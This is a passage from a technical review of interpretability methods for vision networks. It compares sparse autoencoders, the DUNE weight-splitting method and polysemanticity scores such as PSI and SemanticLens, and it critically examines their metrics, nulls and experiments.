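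Fel and colleagues propose a remedy, the archetypal SAE, which builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations. A version that allows small deviations from these averages scored 0.93 for stability on DINOv2 and reconstructed about as well as TopK. Some of that stability may come from initialisation. The published pseudocode starts the directions at cluster centres of the data instead of random values, so runs that share those centres start out alike.

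Stable features could still be consistently wrong, so Fel and colleagues checked them against known content. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and tested whether any single feature indicated that a given object was present. On ResNet-50 activations, the archetypal SAE averaged 96% accuracy and the standard TopK SAE 82%. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and does not enforce sparsity, averaged 83%. The TopK score is poor, because with 20 equally common objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time. This is the most direct evidence here that standard SAEs can fail to separate known objects in a convolutional network, though collages are much simpler than photographs.

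### Interpretable features without training

A feature may look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs on trained language models with SAEs on models with random weights. Several common measures did not always clearly distinguish the two. This may be because the input already has sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves.

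The same could happen with images. Random filters respond to some degree to the edges and patches of colour in photographs, so an SAE might recover an edge detector from an untrained network. This would be less of a concern for a feature that responds to dog faces in any pose, which random filters are unlikely to produce. Gorton's paper doesn't include a random-network control, which would be most useful in early vision.

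Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, the directions *d_i* stayed at random values while the encoder learned as usual. In another, they could move only slightly from their random starting values. On language models, these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. An encoder can evidently learn to activate on recognisable inputs even when its feature's direction is largely arbitrary. Coherent top images are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a direction the network uses.

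### From features back to weights

To explain how a network computes something, a researcher has to connect features to the network's weights. Feeding a feature into a channel of the next layer is straightforward. For a 1×1 convolution with weights *w_u*, substituting the SAE's description of the layer gives

$$w_u \cdot x = w_u \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(w_u \cdot d_i) + w_u \cdot (x - \hat x)$$

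Each feature's contribution is its activation times a fixed number, and the equation is exact as long as the error term stays in.

Connecting a feature to another feature in the next layer is harder. Bozoukov describes multiplying one direction by the weight matrix and then by the other direction. This ignores the ReLU applied to each channel in between, which makes the actual effect depend on which channels are active in the image. Bozoukov also describes removing the activity that best matches a feature, finding what changes most in the next layer, and looking for the feature most similar to that change. Kim and colleagues estimate the links from gradients. These last two methods can show that one feature influences another on particular images, but neither yields a fixed weight that holds for all images.

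Bağcı and colleagues describe standard SAEs as neither stable nor lossless. Their own method goes back to dividing the incoming weights of individual channels.

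## Splitting channels without labels and without changing the network

DUNE ("disentangling units with no error") splits a channel into subunits with their own weights, as the method for clocks and cauliflowers does, but needs neither class labels nor a residual channel. Bağcı and colleagues find the concepts by clustering contributions, which is the idea behind PURE. They then divide every incoming weight among the clusters so that the parts add up to the original channel.

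### From activations to subunits

The method first collects the positions where a channel is most active. PURE used 100 images per channel. In their main experiment, on the transformer DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues sampled two positions from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images. They kept each unit's 400,000 strongest activations, about 16% of the sample.

For each activation, the method records how much every previous-layer channel contributed and scales the resulting vector to length 1. A faint clock and a vivid one then produce the same vector if the previous-layer channels contribute in the same proportions.

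The HDBSCAN algorithm then clusters the lists. It groups points in regions that are denser than their surroundings and leaves scattered points unclustered. Unlike k-means, it can return just one cluster, in which case DUNE doesn't split the channel. This happened with one unit in DINOv2's last layer, while another split into eight.

The clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters automatically, but that number depends on the settings. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the settings to produce about as many subunits as the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in their comparison had features. In DINOv2's last layer, 60,000 activations per unit gave an average of 4.0 subunits, and 400,000 gave 8.0. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 750 raised the average to 11.4. A split into eight subunits therefore doesn't show that a unit has eight concepts, and the number of groups in O'Mahony and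 colleagues' method doesn't count concepts either.

Each cluster gets one subunit. To divide the weight on input *j*, the method compares how much that input contributes in each cluster's representative list, *r̃*. A group *S* of clusters wins the input if

$$\rho \cdot \min_{c \in S} |\tilde r^{(c)}_j| > \max_{c' \notin S} |\tilde r^{(c')}_j|$$

The winning subunits share the weight equally and the others get none. For example, if an input's contributions to three clusters are 8, 6 and 1 and ρ is 0.5, the first two win and get half the weight each. If no group wins, all the subunits get equal shares. Because the rule compares absolute values, an input that strongly inhibits the channel on cauliflower images goes to the cauliflower subunit. The rule printed for the earlier method would have put it in the clock subunit.

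The method divides the bias among the subunits in proportion to each subunit's average share of the weights. It chooses ρ separately for each channel, from 20 values between 0.05 and 1, by measuring how much more strongly each cluster activates its own subunit than the others.

No step involves training, but the clustering is slow. One run on a single layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on one A100 processor, with code that Bağcı and colleagues describe as unoptimized.

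### The three-input channel again

Consider again the invented channel with weights 4, 2 and 6. Suppose the clustering finds a clock cluster in the direction (4, 0, 3) and a cauliflower cluster in the direction (0, 6, 3). Scaled to length 1, they divide the weights as follows:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Clock cluster | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Cauliflower cluster | 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
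| Clock subunit, ρ = 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Cauliflower subunit, ρ = 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Clock subunit, ρ = 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Cauliflower subunit, ρ = 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Inputs 1 and 2 have clear winners at both settings of ρ. For input 3, 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 is less than 0.45, so at ρ = 0.5 neither cluster wins and each subunit gets a weight of 3. At ρ = 0.8, the product is 0.48, which is more than 0.45, so the clock subunit gets the whole weight. Input 3 contributed 3 to both concepts before scaling, and the clock cluster wins it only because that cluster's contributions are smaller overall, which makes 3 a larger part of them.

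On average images of each kind, the activations are:

| | Clock image | Cauliflower image |
|---|---|---|
| Original channel | 7 | 9 |
| Clock subunit, ρ = 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Cauliflower subunit, ρ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Clock subunit, ρ = 0.8 | 7 | 3 |
| Cauliflower subunit, ρ = 0.8 | 0 | 6 |

At both settings, the subunits add up to the original channel. The higher ρ stops the cauliflower subunit from responding to clocks but doubles the clock subunit's response to cauliflowers. The correct subunit's response exceeds the other's by an average of 5 at both settings, so neither split is clearly better.

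Sharing the weight also changes the effect of an ablation. With ρ at 0.5, setting the clock subunit to zero lowers the activation from 7 to 1.5 on the clock image and from 9 to 7.5 on the cauliflower image. A researcher no longer has to decide what to do with a residual channel, but the shared input is no easier to interpret, and each subunit now contains part of it.

### How the study measures purity and faithfulness

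Bağcı and colleagues judge how monosemantic the subunits are by the same three measures as in their comparison of clustering methods. The similarity score, which they call the C-Score, compares the original network's representations of a unit's 100 strongest images, each taken at the position where the activation peaks. If *e_i* is the representation for image *i*, scaled to length 1, and *w_i* is a weight that rises with the activation, the score is the weighted average cosine similarity over all pairs of different images:

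$$C = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j\,(e_i \cdot e_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j}$$

The C-Score adapts an earlier measure, the MonoSemanticity score. That measure takes its representations from a separate image model, as *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes. The C-Score uses the network's own representations instead, so its similarity measurements don't depend on a second model.

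Suppose all clock images share one representation, all cauliflower images share another perpendicular to it, and every image has the same weight. A unit with 50 of each among its top images would score about 50%, and one with 90 clocks and 10 cauliflowers would score 82%. Real photographs of one concept vary, so a unit that responds only to dogs could score lower than a mixed unit in this example.

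The researchers give the three vision-language judges the nine images that activate each unit most strongly. A majority vote decides each comparison, and the researchers rank the methods by the share they win.

The predictability score, SIM@1, is the correlation, as a percentage, between a unit's real activation and the activation predicted from its best concept. The researchers choose that concept on one set of images. On other images, a model similar to CLIP estimates how strongly the concept is present, and that estimate gives the predicted activation.

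Two further measures test faithfulness, or how well the parts preserve the original network. One is the network's ImageNet accuracy when its remaining layers run on the reconstructed activations. The other is *R*², the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for.

### Results on DINOv2

Two of the strongest kinds of SAE in the comparison on DINOv2's last layer were the archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues and Matching Pursuit, which picks its active features one at a time.

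| Method | C-Score | Judges' win rate | Accuracy | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit units | 36.2 | 42.8% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 55.8% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 57.0% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 66.9% | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE also more than tripled SIM@1, from 10.49 to 34.09. But the higher score corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, so one concept still explains only about 12% of the variance in a typical subunit's activation.

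The judges ranked Semi-NMF first, with wins in 78.1% of its comparisons, and DUNE second. Semi-NMF is a relative of the matrix factorization that Colin and colleagues tested on people. But on a vision transformer trained with labels, DUNE came first with 79.1%, and Semi-NMF won 46.6%.

Bağcı and colleagues present these results as an escape from a trade-off in which existing methods gain purity only by losing some of the original activations. Some of the SAEs do show this trade-off. On the labelled transformer, the archetypal SAE had the highest C-Score of any SAE, 59.2, but an *R*² of only 80%. A variant called JumpReLU reconstructed the activations almost perfectly there but scored 31.8, less than the unsplit units. But on DINOv2, Matching Pursuit beat the archetypal SAE in all four columns of the table, so the trade-off is not strict. The researchers chose each SAE's settings for reconstruction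 and sparsity, and settings chosen for purity might have narrowed DUNE's lead.

The comparison also depends on the network's size and the number of subunits. With about four subunits per unit instead of eight, DUNE's SIM@1 on DINOv2 was 28.6, below all four SAEs tested at that size, which scored between 32 and 40. DUNE also had the lowest SIM@1 of the five methods on the larger DINOv2, though it had the highest C-Score in both cases.

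### Results on a convolutional network

ConvNeXtV2-Base is the only convolutional network in the study, and its results are in an appendix. The last linear layer of its final stage works as a 1×1 convolution, and Bağcı and colleagues split that layer's channels into an average of 7.6 subunits each.

| Method | C-Score | SIM@1 | Judges' rank | Accuracy | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit channels | 9.9 | 18.2 | 6 | 86.74% | 100% |
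| Archetypal SAE | 17.4 | 19.1 | 5 | 86.66% | 73.9% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 23.4 | 27.5 | 3 | 86.67% | 84.4% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 25.7 | 29.8 | 1 | 86.70% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 30.4 | 33.0 | 2 | 86.69% | 84.0% |
| DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 | 4 | 86.74% | 100% |

The C-Score more than tripled and was the best of the six. But SIM@1 rose by only 0.3 points, less than its standard deviation of 0.6 across three samples of the data, and the judges preferred three of the four SAEs to DUNE. On two of the three purity measures, DUNE did worse on the convolutional network than several existing methods.

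The exact split's advantage in faithfulness also matters less here. Replacing the activations with the Matching Pursuit reconstruction lowered accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, a net loss of about 25 correct predictions on the 50,000 test images, and nearly doubled SIM@1. The reconstruction therefore seems a better choice than an exact split for a researcher who wants to explain this network's typical predictions. The exact split is still safer for someone who studies rare classes, because a small average loss could be concentrated in a few of them and because the SAE leaves about 16% of the variance unexplained.

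The C-Score may have risen while SIM@1 did not because the two measures are computed on different sets of images. The C-Score covers only the 100 images that activate a subunit most strongly, where the subunit's own inputs probably dominate. SIM@1 also covers images in which the concept is weak or absent, where the shared inputs could still drive the subunit.

The clustering settings are another possible reason. Bağcı and colleagues tested changes to one setting at a time on DINOv2, with about four subunits per unit. Of the nine versions, their default had the highest C-Score, 62.7, and the lowest SIM@1, 28.6. Compressing the contribution lists before clustering gave a C-Score of 54.2 and a SIM@1 of 39.2. Different settings might therefore suit ConvNeXtV2 better, but the test covered only DINOv2.

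The choice of ρ mattered much less. With one fixed value for all of DINOv2's units, the C-Score stayed between 61.9 and 64.5 for every ρ from 0.05 to 0.95, so choosing ρ separately for each unit gained little. At ρ = 1 the C-Score fell to 50.1, while SIM@1 hardly changed. Bağcı and colleagues attribute the fall to splits that are too exclusive. That explanation seems incomplete, because ρ = 0.95 should already assign most inputs the same way as ρ = 1.

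### Any division of the weights is lossless

The exact reconstruction doesn't depend on the clusters. The weights (4, 2, 6) are also the sum of (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 6), and of two copies of (2, 1, 3). Because the layer is linear, each of these pairs reproduces the original channel on every image, even though the subunits in the second pair are identical and separate nothing. An *R*² of 100% is therefore guaranteed. It means that the split lost nothing, but it is no evidence that the parts correspond to concepts the network has learned.

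Other exact transformations can make units less pure. Principal component analysis with as many directions as DINOv2's layer has units also reaches an *R*² of 100%, but its C-Score of 23.4 and SIM@1 of 9.1 were both lower than those of the unsplit units.

Researchers who split a whole network's weights into parts treat an exact sum as one of several requirements. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) trains its parts to add up to the original weights, but it also requires each part to be simple and a few parts to be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims for as few causally important parts as possible on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls a correct sum "parameter-faithfulness" and distinguishes it from "mechanistic faithfulness", for which it uses separate training losses.

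DUNE is parameter-faithful by construction. A test closer to the other requirement would be to keep only the clock subunit on a clock image, set the rest to zero, and check whether the prediction stays the same. In the three-input example with ρ at 0.5, the clock subunit alone contributes 5.5 of the original 7.

Evidence that DUNE's particular division is meaningful has to come from the purity measures and a control. For DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues provide a good control, the random division of the weights described earlier. It was just as lossless as DUNE and produced as many subunits, but they scored about the same on purity as the unsplit units. DUNE's clusters must therefore reflect something real about which inputs act together.

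ConvNeXtV2 has no random-division control. Random division probably wouldn't triple its C-Score, since it changed the score little on DINOv2. But it raised SIM@1 on DINOv2 by 2.9 points, about nine times DUNE's gain on ConvNeXtV2.

Even with the control, the results only indicate that different kinds of image reach a unit through different inputs. As with the split of channel 1660, later layers still receive only the sum.

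### Removing a concept from captions

Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether editing subunits changes a model's output in the expected way. They split one layer of the image encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words, and tested 2,955 pairs of an image and an object mentioned in its original caption.

For each pair, they asked the model whether the object was in the image and used attribution to find the units that favoured "yes". They then suppressed some or all of these units and generated a new caption. A language model judged whether the caption still mentioned the object, and the researchers counted how many of the other objects remained. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall score. At the best of the tested settings for each method, the results were:

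| Units edited | Object removed | Other objects kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 55.4% | 41.3% | 22.9 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 47.5% | 64.0% | 30.4 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 52.9% | 60.4% | 31.9 |
| DUNE | 69.1% | 56.3% | 38.9 |

DUNE got its best result by setting all the chosen subunits to zero. The same edit on the original units removed the object in only 18.9% of cases. The subunits allow more effective edits, but at this setting the captions also lost almost half of the other objects.

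The score overstates how complete some removals are. After one edit, the model described a maroon and yellow train as a maroon and yellow tractor, and after another it called a pizza a flatbread. Both count as successes because the original word is gone, but the model still responded to most of the object's appearance.

The test doesn't include a random split as a baseline. One would be especially useful here because smaller parts make it easier to pick out what favours "yes", even if the parts are meaningless. Suppose some inputs to a unit add 5 to the evidence for "train" and others subtract 3. Removing the whole unit takes away 2. If a random split put those two groups of inputs in different subunits, attribution would select the subunit that adds 5, and removing it would take away 5. This effect could account for some of DUNE's advantage over the original units.

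In Korznikov and colleagues' tests of causal editing on language models, sparse autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. A successful edit can therefore be weak evidence that a method has found the right parts.

### Repeated runs

DUNE scored 91.66% for stability on DINOv2, compared with 86.85% for the archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues designed to be stable. Both scores are average cosine similarities between the directions found in repeated runs, but the runs varied for different reasons. The SAE started from different random values each time. DUNE has no random starting values, so Bağcı and colleagues repeated the same calculation on the same data. Its results varied only because the accelerated clustering software is not perfectly repeatable.

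The matching also favours DUNE somewhat, because it pairs subunits only within the same original unit, and those can resemble each other when they share inputs. The subunits (4, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 3) from the three-input example have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so even a wrong match between them would score 0.5. Still, the result means that a researcher who repeats the procedure will get nearly the same subunits. It doesn't show whether a different sample of images would also produce them, which matters more for deciding what a channel responds to.

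### Where the method applies

DUNE currently handles linear layers and 1×1 convolutions. That covers the last convolution in each block of ResNet-50, including the one that produces channel 1660, but not the 3×3 convolutions that make up most of ResNet-34. DUNE could be extended to larger filters, because contributions add up exactly there too. This would require choosing whether to assign each input channel as a whole or each position in the filter separately.

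The subunits are also dense, meaning that they are active to some extent on most inputs, whereas an SAE feature is usually zero. When Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to language models, one standard test counted a unit as active above 1% of its maximum. This low threshold treated DUNE's weak responses like its strong ones, so they added versions with thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Subunits can also take negative values, and it is unclear what these mean. For a subunit that responds to clocks, a negative value might mean that something in the image inhibits the response, or only that a shared input with a negative weight was active.

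DUNE splits each channel separately, so several channels may end up with a subunit for the same concept. Bağcı and colleagues suggest pruning subunits whose activations are strongly correlated, but deleting a duplicate outright would remove part of its original channel, so the split would no longer be lossless. One subunit may also hold only a fraction of what the layer encodes about a concept. If the layer represents dogs by a combination of ten channels, DUNE can produce ten dog subunits, but it has no step that joins them into a single direction.

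## Scores that say how polysemantic a channel is

Splitting channels with DUNE is slow, and some channels have only one meaning. Researchers could use a score for polysemanticity to decide which channels to split first and to compare whole layers and networks. Gupta and Kumar designed the Polysemanticity Index (PSI) for this and calculated it for layer3 and layer4 of ResNet-50, the last two of the network's four stages.

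### How the index works

The method calculates three scores, *S*, *Q* and *D*, from the CLIP embeddings of each channel's 50 strongest patches. The patches come from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

*S* measures how cleanly the patches separate into clusters. K-means divides them into two, three, four and five clusters in turn. For each patch, *a* is the average distance to the other patches in its cluster, and *b* is the average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette coefficient is

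$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A patch's silhouette is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and about 0 when the patch lies between two clusters. *S* is the highest average silhouette over different numbers of clusters.

*Q* measures whether the clusters match the class labels of the photographs. It is the normalized mutual information between each patch's label *y* and its cluster *l*:

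$$Q = \frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y)+H(l)}$$

The entropy *H* is higher when the labels or clusters are more varied, and *I* is how much information the labels and clusters provide about each other. *Q* is 1 if every class has its own cluster and 0 if classes and clusters are unrelated.

*D* measures how clearly CLIP matches each cluster to words. Gupta and Kumar put 267 concepts, 200 of them class names, into six sentence templates to get 1,602 prompts. For each cluster, the method finds the two prompts most similar to its average embedding and subtracts the lower similarity from the higher. *D* is the average of these differences.

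Random data can also produce some clustering. The method therefore recalculates each score on 20 randomized versions of the data, which form its null distribution. It then measures how far the real score lies above their mean μ, in units of their standard deviation σ. A sigmoid function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the index is the product of the three:

$$\hat S=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{S-\mu_S}{\sigma_S+\epsilon}\right), \qquad \mathrm{PSI}=\hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D$$

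Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a channel with no structure gets 0.5³, or 0.125.

The multiplication is looser than the logical AND that Gupta and Kumar describe, in which only channels with strong evidence of all three kinds score high. A channel at chance on one part and far above chance on the other two gets 0.5, which is more than the 0.39 (0.73³) for a channel one standard deviation above chance on every part.

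Channel 1680 in layer4 is a high-scoring example. About 54% of its patches show vertical, column-like structures and the other 46% show foliage or textured backgrounds. Channel 1721, which responds to dog faces, scores lower.

### Variants of one concept

A high score should mean that a channel responds to unrelated things. But all three parts can also be high for a channel with a single concept that comes in distinct variants. Some invented distances show the problem for *S*:

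| Clusters | Average distance within | Average distance between | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks and cauliflowers | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Dog faces from the left and from the right | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The two kinds of dog face are four times closer together than clocks and cauliflowers, but both pairs can get the same silhouette score, because it depends only on the ratio of distances within clusters to distances between them. The silhouette also needs at least two clusters. Gupta and Kumar report that most high-scoring channels split best into two or three, but their method, unlike that of Bağcı and colleagues, could not have chosen one.

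*Q* has the same weakness when the variants have separate labels. A dog channel whose clusters match two breeds gets a perfect 1, just like a channel whose clusters match clocks and cauliflowers.

*D* does not correct for this, because it never compares one cluster with another. Suppose a channel responds only to school buses, and its patches form one cluster of front views and one of side views. "School bus" could clearly be the best match for both clusters, which would make *D* high. Channel 1721 may have a low *D* only because many breed names match a dog face about equally well. If the method treats all 1,602 prompts separately, the two best matches may also be the same word in two different templates, and the gap between them would then reflect phrasing.

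*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, calls a unit faceted if it responds to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if those things are unrelated in meaning, such as dice and poetry. PSI doesn't make this distinction, so a faceted channel can score as high as a polysemantic one.

### The null for the clusters

The null distribution for *S* should represent patches with no cluster structure. To produce it, the method applies the same random rotation to all 50 embeddings. But a rotation preserves the distance between every pair of points, as Gupta and Kumar note, and the silhouette depends only on these distances. The rotated patches therefore have the same silhouette as the real ones, apart from small differences when k-means starts from different random centres, so every channel should have an *Ŝ* of about 0.5.

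The reported results are very different from this. Gupta and Kumar use the AUROC to measure how well the index separates real channels from null data. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen null one, so an index that does no better than chance gets 0.5.

| Score | AUROC, layer4 | AUROC, layer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.987 | 0.940 |
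| *Ŝ* alone | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| *Q̂* alone | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| *D̂* alone | 0.874 | 0.820 |

The part that should be useless separates real data from the null perfectly in layer4. Presumably the code did something other than what the paper describes. It may have rotated each embedding separately, which would turn the patches into random directions. In 512 dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so they form no clusters. Almost any set of real photographs would score higher than this null, even 50 photographs of dog faces, so an AUROC of 1.000 would be unsurprising. Or k-means may have had more attempts to find a good split of the real data than of the rotated data. Under either explanation, a high *Ŝ* isn't evidence that a channel has more than one concept.

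The paper describes two possible nulls for *D*. One shuffles which text belongs to which text embedding, and it has a similar flaw because shuffling changes the name of the best match but not the gap between the best and second-best matches. The other uses words from an unrelated domain, so it mostly tests whether the real vocabulary suits photographs. The null for *Q* is sound because it shuffles the cluster assignments, which breaks any link between clusters and classes and changes nothing else.

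Even with sound nulls, an AUROC of 0.987 would show only that the index separates real channels from null data, not that it detects polysemanticity. A score that responded to any recognisable structure, whether a channel had one concept or five, would also do well. If beating the null indicated polysemanticity, nearly every channel in layer4 would be polysemantic.

### Higher scores in later layers

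Gupta and Kumar found that the median channel in layer4 scores higher than three-quarters of the channels in layer3, and the difference between the layers is far too large to be chance. They conclude that deeper layers pack complex concepts into fewer channels, partly through superposition.

The difference could also come from how the index works. *Q* can only be above chance if patches in the same cluster tend to share class labels. Suppose a channel responds to fur and latticework, and its 50 patches come from 50 different classes, 25 for each texture. Even if the clusters were perfectly separate, *Q* would be 0.30 both before and after shuffling the labels, because no two patches share a label in either case. The channel would get a *Q̂* of 0.5, the same as a channel with no structure.

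High-scoring channels in layer3 tend to respond to textures and simple patterns, such as fur, stripes and arches, which Gupta and Kumar say can appear across many classes. In layer4 they respond more to objects and their parts, such as dog faces and car wheels. So *Q* would favour layer4 even if mixed channels were equally common in both layers. Kim and colleagues labelled 200 sparse autoencoder features per layer in three vision transformers and also found that the kind of content changes with depth, as it generally does in convolutional networks.

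*D* probably favours layer4 too, since three-quarters of its vocabulary is class names. The crops are also larger in later layers, and a crop showing a whole car is easier to match to a label than one showing only a strip of its paint.

One could estimate how much of the trend is real by comparing the layers on a score that doesn't use labels or words, with crops of equal size. By the argument in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, even a real increase in mixing wouldn't point to superposition in particular.

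### Unstable rankings

A ranking of channels is useful for screening only if small changes to the method don't reorder it. Gupta and Kumar compared the ranking computed from 50 patches with rankings computed from fewer patches. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was roughly 0.21 with 10 patches and 0.42 with 40.

The result for 40 patches is more worrying because the 40 strongest patches are all among the strongest 50, so the order changed a great deal even though four-fifths of the data stayed the same. The paper's main text calls the rankings robust to reasonable changes in the settings, but a figure caption says they remain sensitive to the number of patches, and the results support the caption. A researcher who used the index to choose 100 channels for splitting would probably get quite different lists with 40 patches and with 50.

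*D* also depends on the choice of text encoder. Gupta and Kumar calculated it for 200 channels with two different CLIP text encoders, and the rank correlation between the results was only about 0.21. They acknowledge that how distinct a concept seems depends on the language model.

The sigmoid may make these problems worse. A channel 5 standard deviations above chance on one part of the score gets 0.993 for that part, and a channel 10 standard deviations above gets 0.99995. If many channels are this far above chance on *S* and *Q*, those parts barely distinguish them, and *D* largely decides their ranking. The small number of null samples also adds noise, since a standard deviation estimated from 20 samples is typically off by about 16%.

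### Swapping patches

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters have a causal effect on the channels. They took ten high-scoring channels in layer4, replaced the patch of an image that activated the channel most, and measured the change in activation:

| Change to the image | Effect on the channel |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster | Rose by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range |
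| Patch from the channel's other cluster | Fell significantly |
| Patch from an unrelated channel | Fell significantly |
| Patch from the same cluster, placed elsewhere | Almost no change |

They read this as strong evidence that the clusters are real, because the channel responds to features of one cluster and not to just any patch that activates it strongly elsewhere.

A polysemantic channel should respond to both of its concepts. If channel 1680 responds to columns and to foliage, replacing columns with foliage should keep its activation high, because the patches in both clusters are among the channel's 50 strongest. Instead, the activation fell, as it did when the replacement patches came from unrelated channels. Taken at face value, this result counts against the claim that these channels respond to either concept on its own.

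A more likely explanation is that the channel's response depends on what surrounds the patch. Foliage pasted into a photograph of columns has pieces of column around it and a visible edge, while a patch from another photograph of columns blends in better. The channel may respond less to a mixture of the two than to columns among columns or foliage among foliage. A polysemantic channel could behave this way, but the experiment would then be measuring how well a patch fits its new surroundings.

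The original patch and its replacement come from the same cluster of top patches, so swaps should lower the activation about as often as they raise it. The activation instead rose by 0.15 on average, which may mean that the replacements were stronger examples than the originals.

A convolutional channel applies the same filter at every position, so if a patch activates the channel, the activation should appear wherever the patch is placed. Gupta and Kumar measured the activation at the original position after placing the patch elsewhere, but they take the lack of change as a sign that the feature's location matters.

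A clearer test would be to show the network each patch alone on a plain background. A polysemantic channel should respond strongly to patches from both clusters and weakly to patches from other channels. The experiment should also include low-scoring channels, to check whether high-scoring ones really behave differently.

### Width and architecture

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses a simpler score. It divides the embeddings of a neuron's top images into two clusters and takes 1 minus the cosine similarity of the cluster centres. Unlike the silhouette, this score depends on the absolute distance between the clusters, so a channel that responds to both left-facing and right-facing dogs should score low. But the score has no null distribution, so there is no natural threshold above which a channel counts as polysemantic.

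The same study compared its measures with the judgments of more than 218 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and found correlations above 0.74. This is better support than PSI has, though according to the study these participants are often in a hurry. The computed measures were often better than the participants at picking out the odd concept among three.

The SemanticLens results suggest that narrow networks such as ResNet-18 have more polysemantic neurons in the penultimate layer, as the shortage account of superposition predicts. Dreyer and colleagues had seen signs of the opposite in PURE's CLIP test, where ResNet-34 seemed less polysemantic than the wider ResNet-101. The difference between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 is unlikely to explain the conflict, because both have the same number of channels in that layer.

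The scores themselves might. The CLIP test measures how much more alike the images become after a split. Suppose a channel has two equally large clusters, each with an average internal similarity of *w*, and the cosine similarity of their centres is *c*. The similarity between images from different clusters then averages *wc*, and splitting raises the average similarity by

$$w-\frac{w+wc}{2}=\frac{w(1-c)}{2}$$

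The SemanticLens score is 1 − *c*. Suppose *c* stays at 0.5 while the clusters become looser, so that *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The gain from splitting then halves from 0.2 to 0.1, but the SemanticLens score stays at 0.5. Narrow networks could therefore show smaller gains just because their clusters are looser. Dreyer and colleagues measured distances instead of similarities, but a similar effect should apply. In the SemanticLens user study, a score for the gain from splitting agreed less well with people's judgments.

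Convolutional networks seem easier to interpret than vision transformers, though the evidence is indirect. In the SemanticLens comparison, the top images of a ResNet neuron were more alike than those of a transformer neuron. The study attributes this to the ReLU, which ties a high activation to a specific pattern, whereas transformers often use other activation functions. *VisionLogic* (2025) also suggests that activation functions play a part. In its examples, a transformer tends to use more features for each visual concept, while ResNet's encodings are sparser and more distinct. But spreading a concept over many features does not by itself make any of them polysemantic. *VisionLogic* also counts one ResNet feature as polysemantic because it covers both a squirrel's tail and its paws, which many people would call parts of one concept.

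Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, present what they call the first systematic comparison of polysemanticity across convolutional networks and transformers. Their method groups each neuron's concepts into clusters and chooses the number of clusters automatically. This avoids the errors that a fixed number caused in PURE, though the number may still depend on the clustering settings, as it does in DUNE. The same procedure works for both architectures because it doesn't use architecture-specific rules for tracing contributions. They also study how polysemanticity varies with depth and how it forms through different computational pathways.

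Training also affects how polysemantic neurons are, even within the same architecture. The SemanticLens study compared two versions of ResNet-50 and found clearer neurons in the one with more extensive training. The other version had a neuron for mop-like textures, which it used for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a coat like a mop. Judged by class labels, this neuron has two meanings, although one texture explains both. In the same study, penalizing large activations during training lowered the polysemanticity score. Drop-out, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made the neurons of VGG-13 clearer but more redundant, and had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

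### Better nulls and planted answers

A sound null for polysemanticity would represent a channel with one concept that varies as much as the real patches do. It could be built by drawing 50 points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the channel's embeddings, clustering them in the same way, and recording the silhouette. Fifty patches are too few to determine the covariance in 512 dimensions, so the embeddings would first have to be reduced to a few dimensions. The null could also be built from real images of concepts that people agree are single, such as dog faces or school buses. It would then include ordinary variation in pose and viewpoint, and a channel would count as polysemantic only if its silhouette were higher than that variation produces.

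Either null would need far more than 20 samples. With only 20, a channel with no extra structure has a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all. If none of the 2,048 channels in layer4 had extra structure, about 98 would still beat all 20 by chance.

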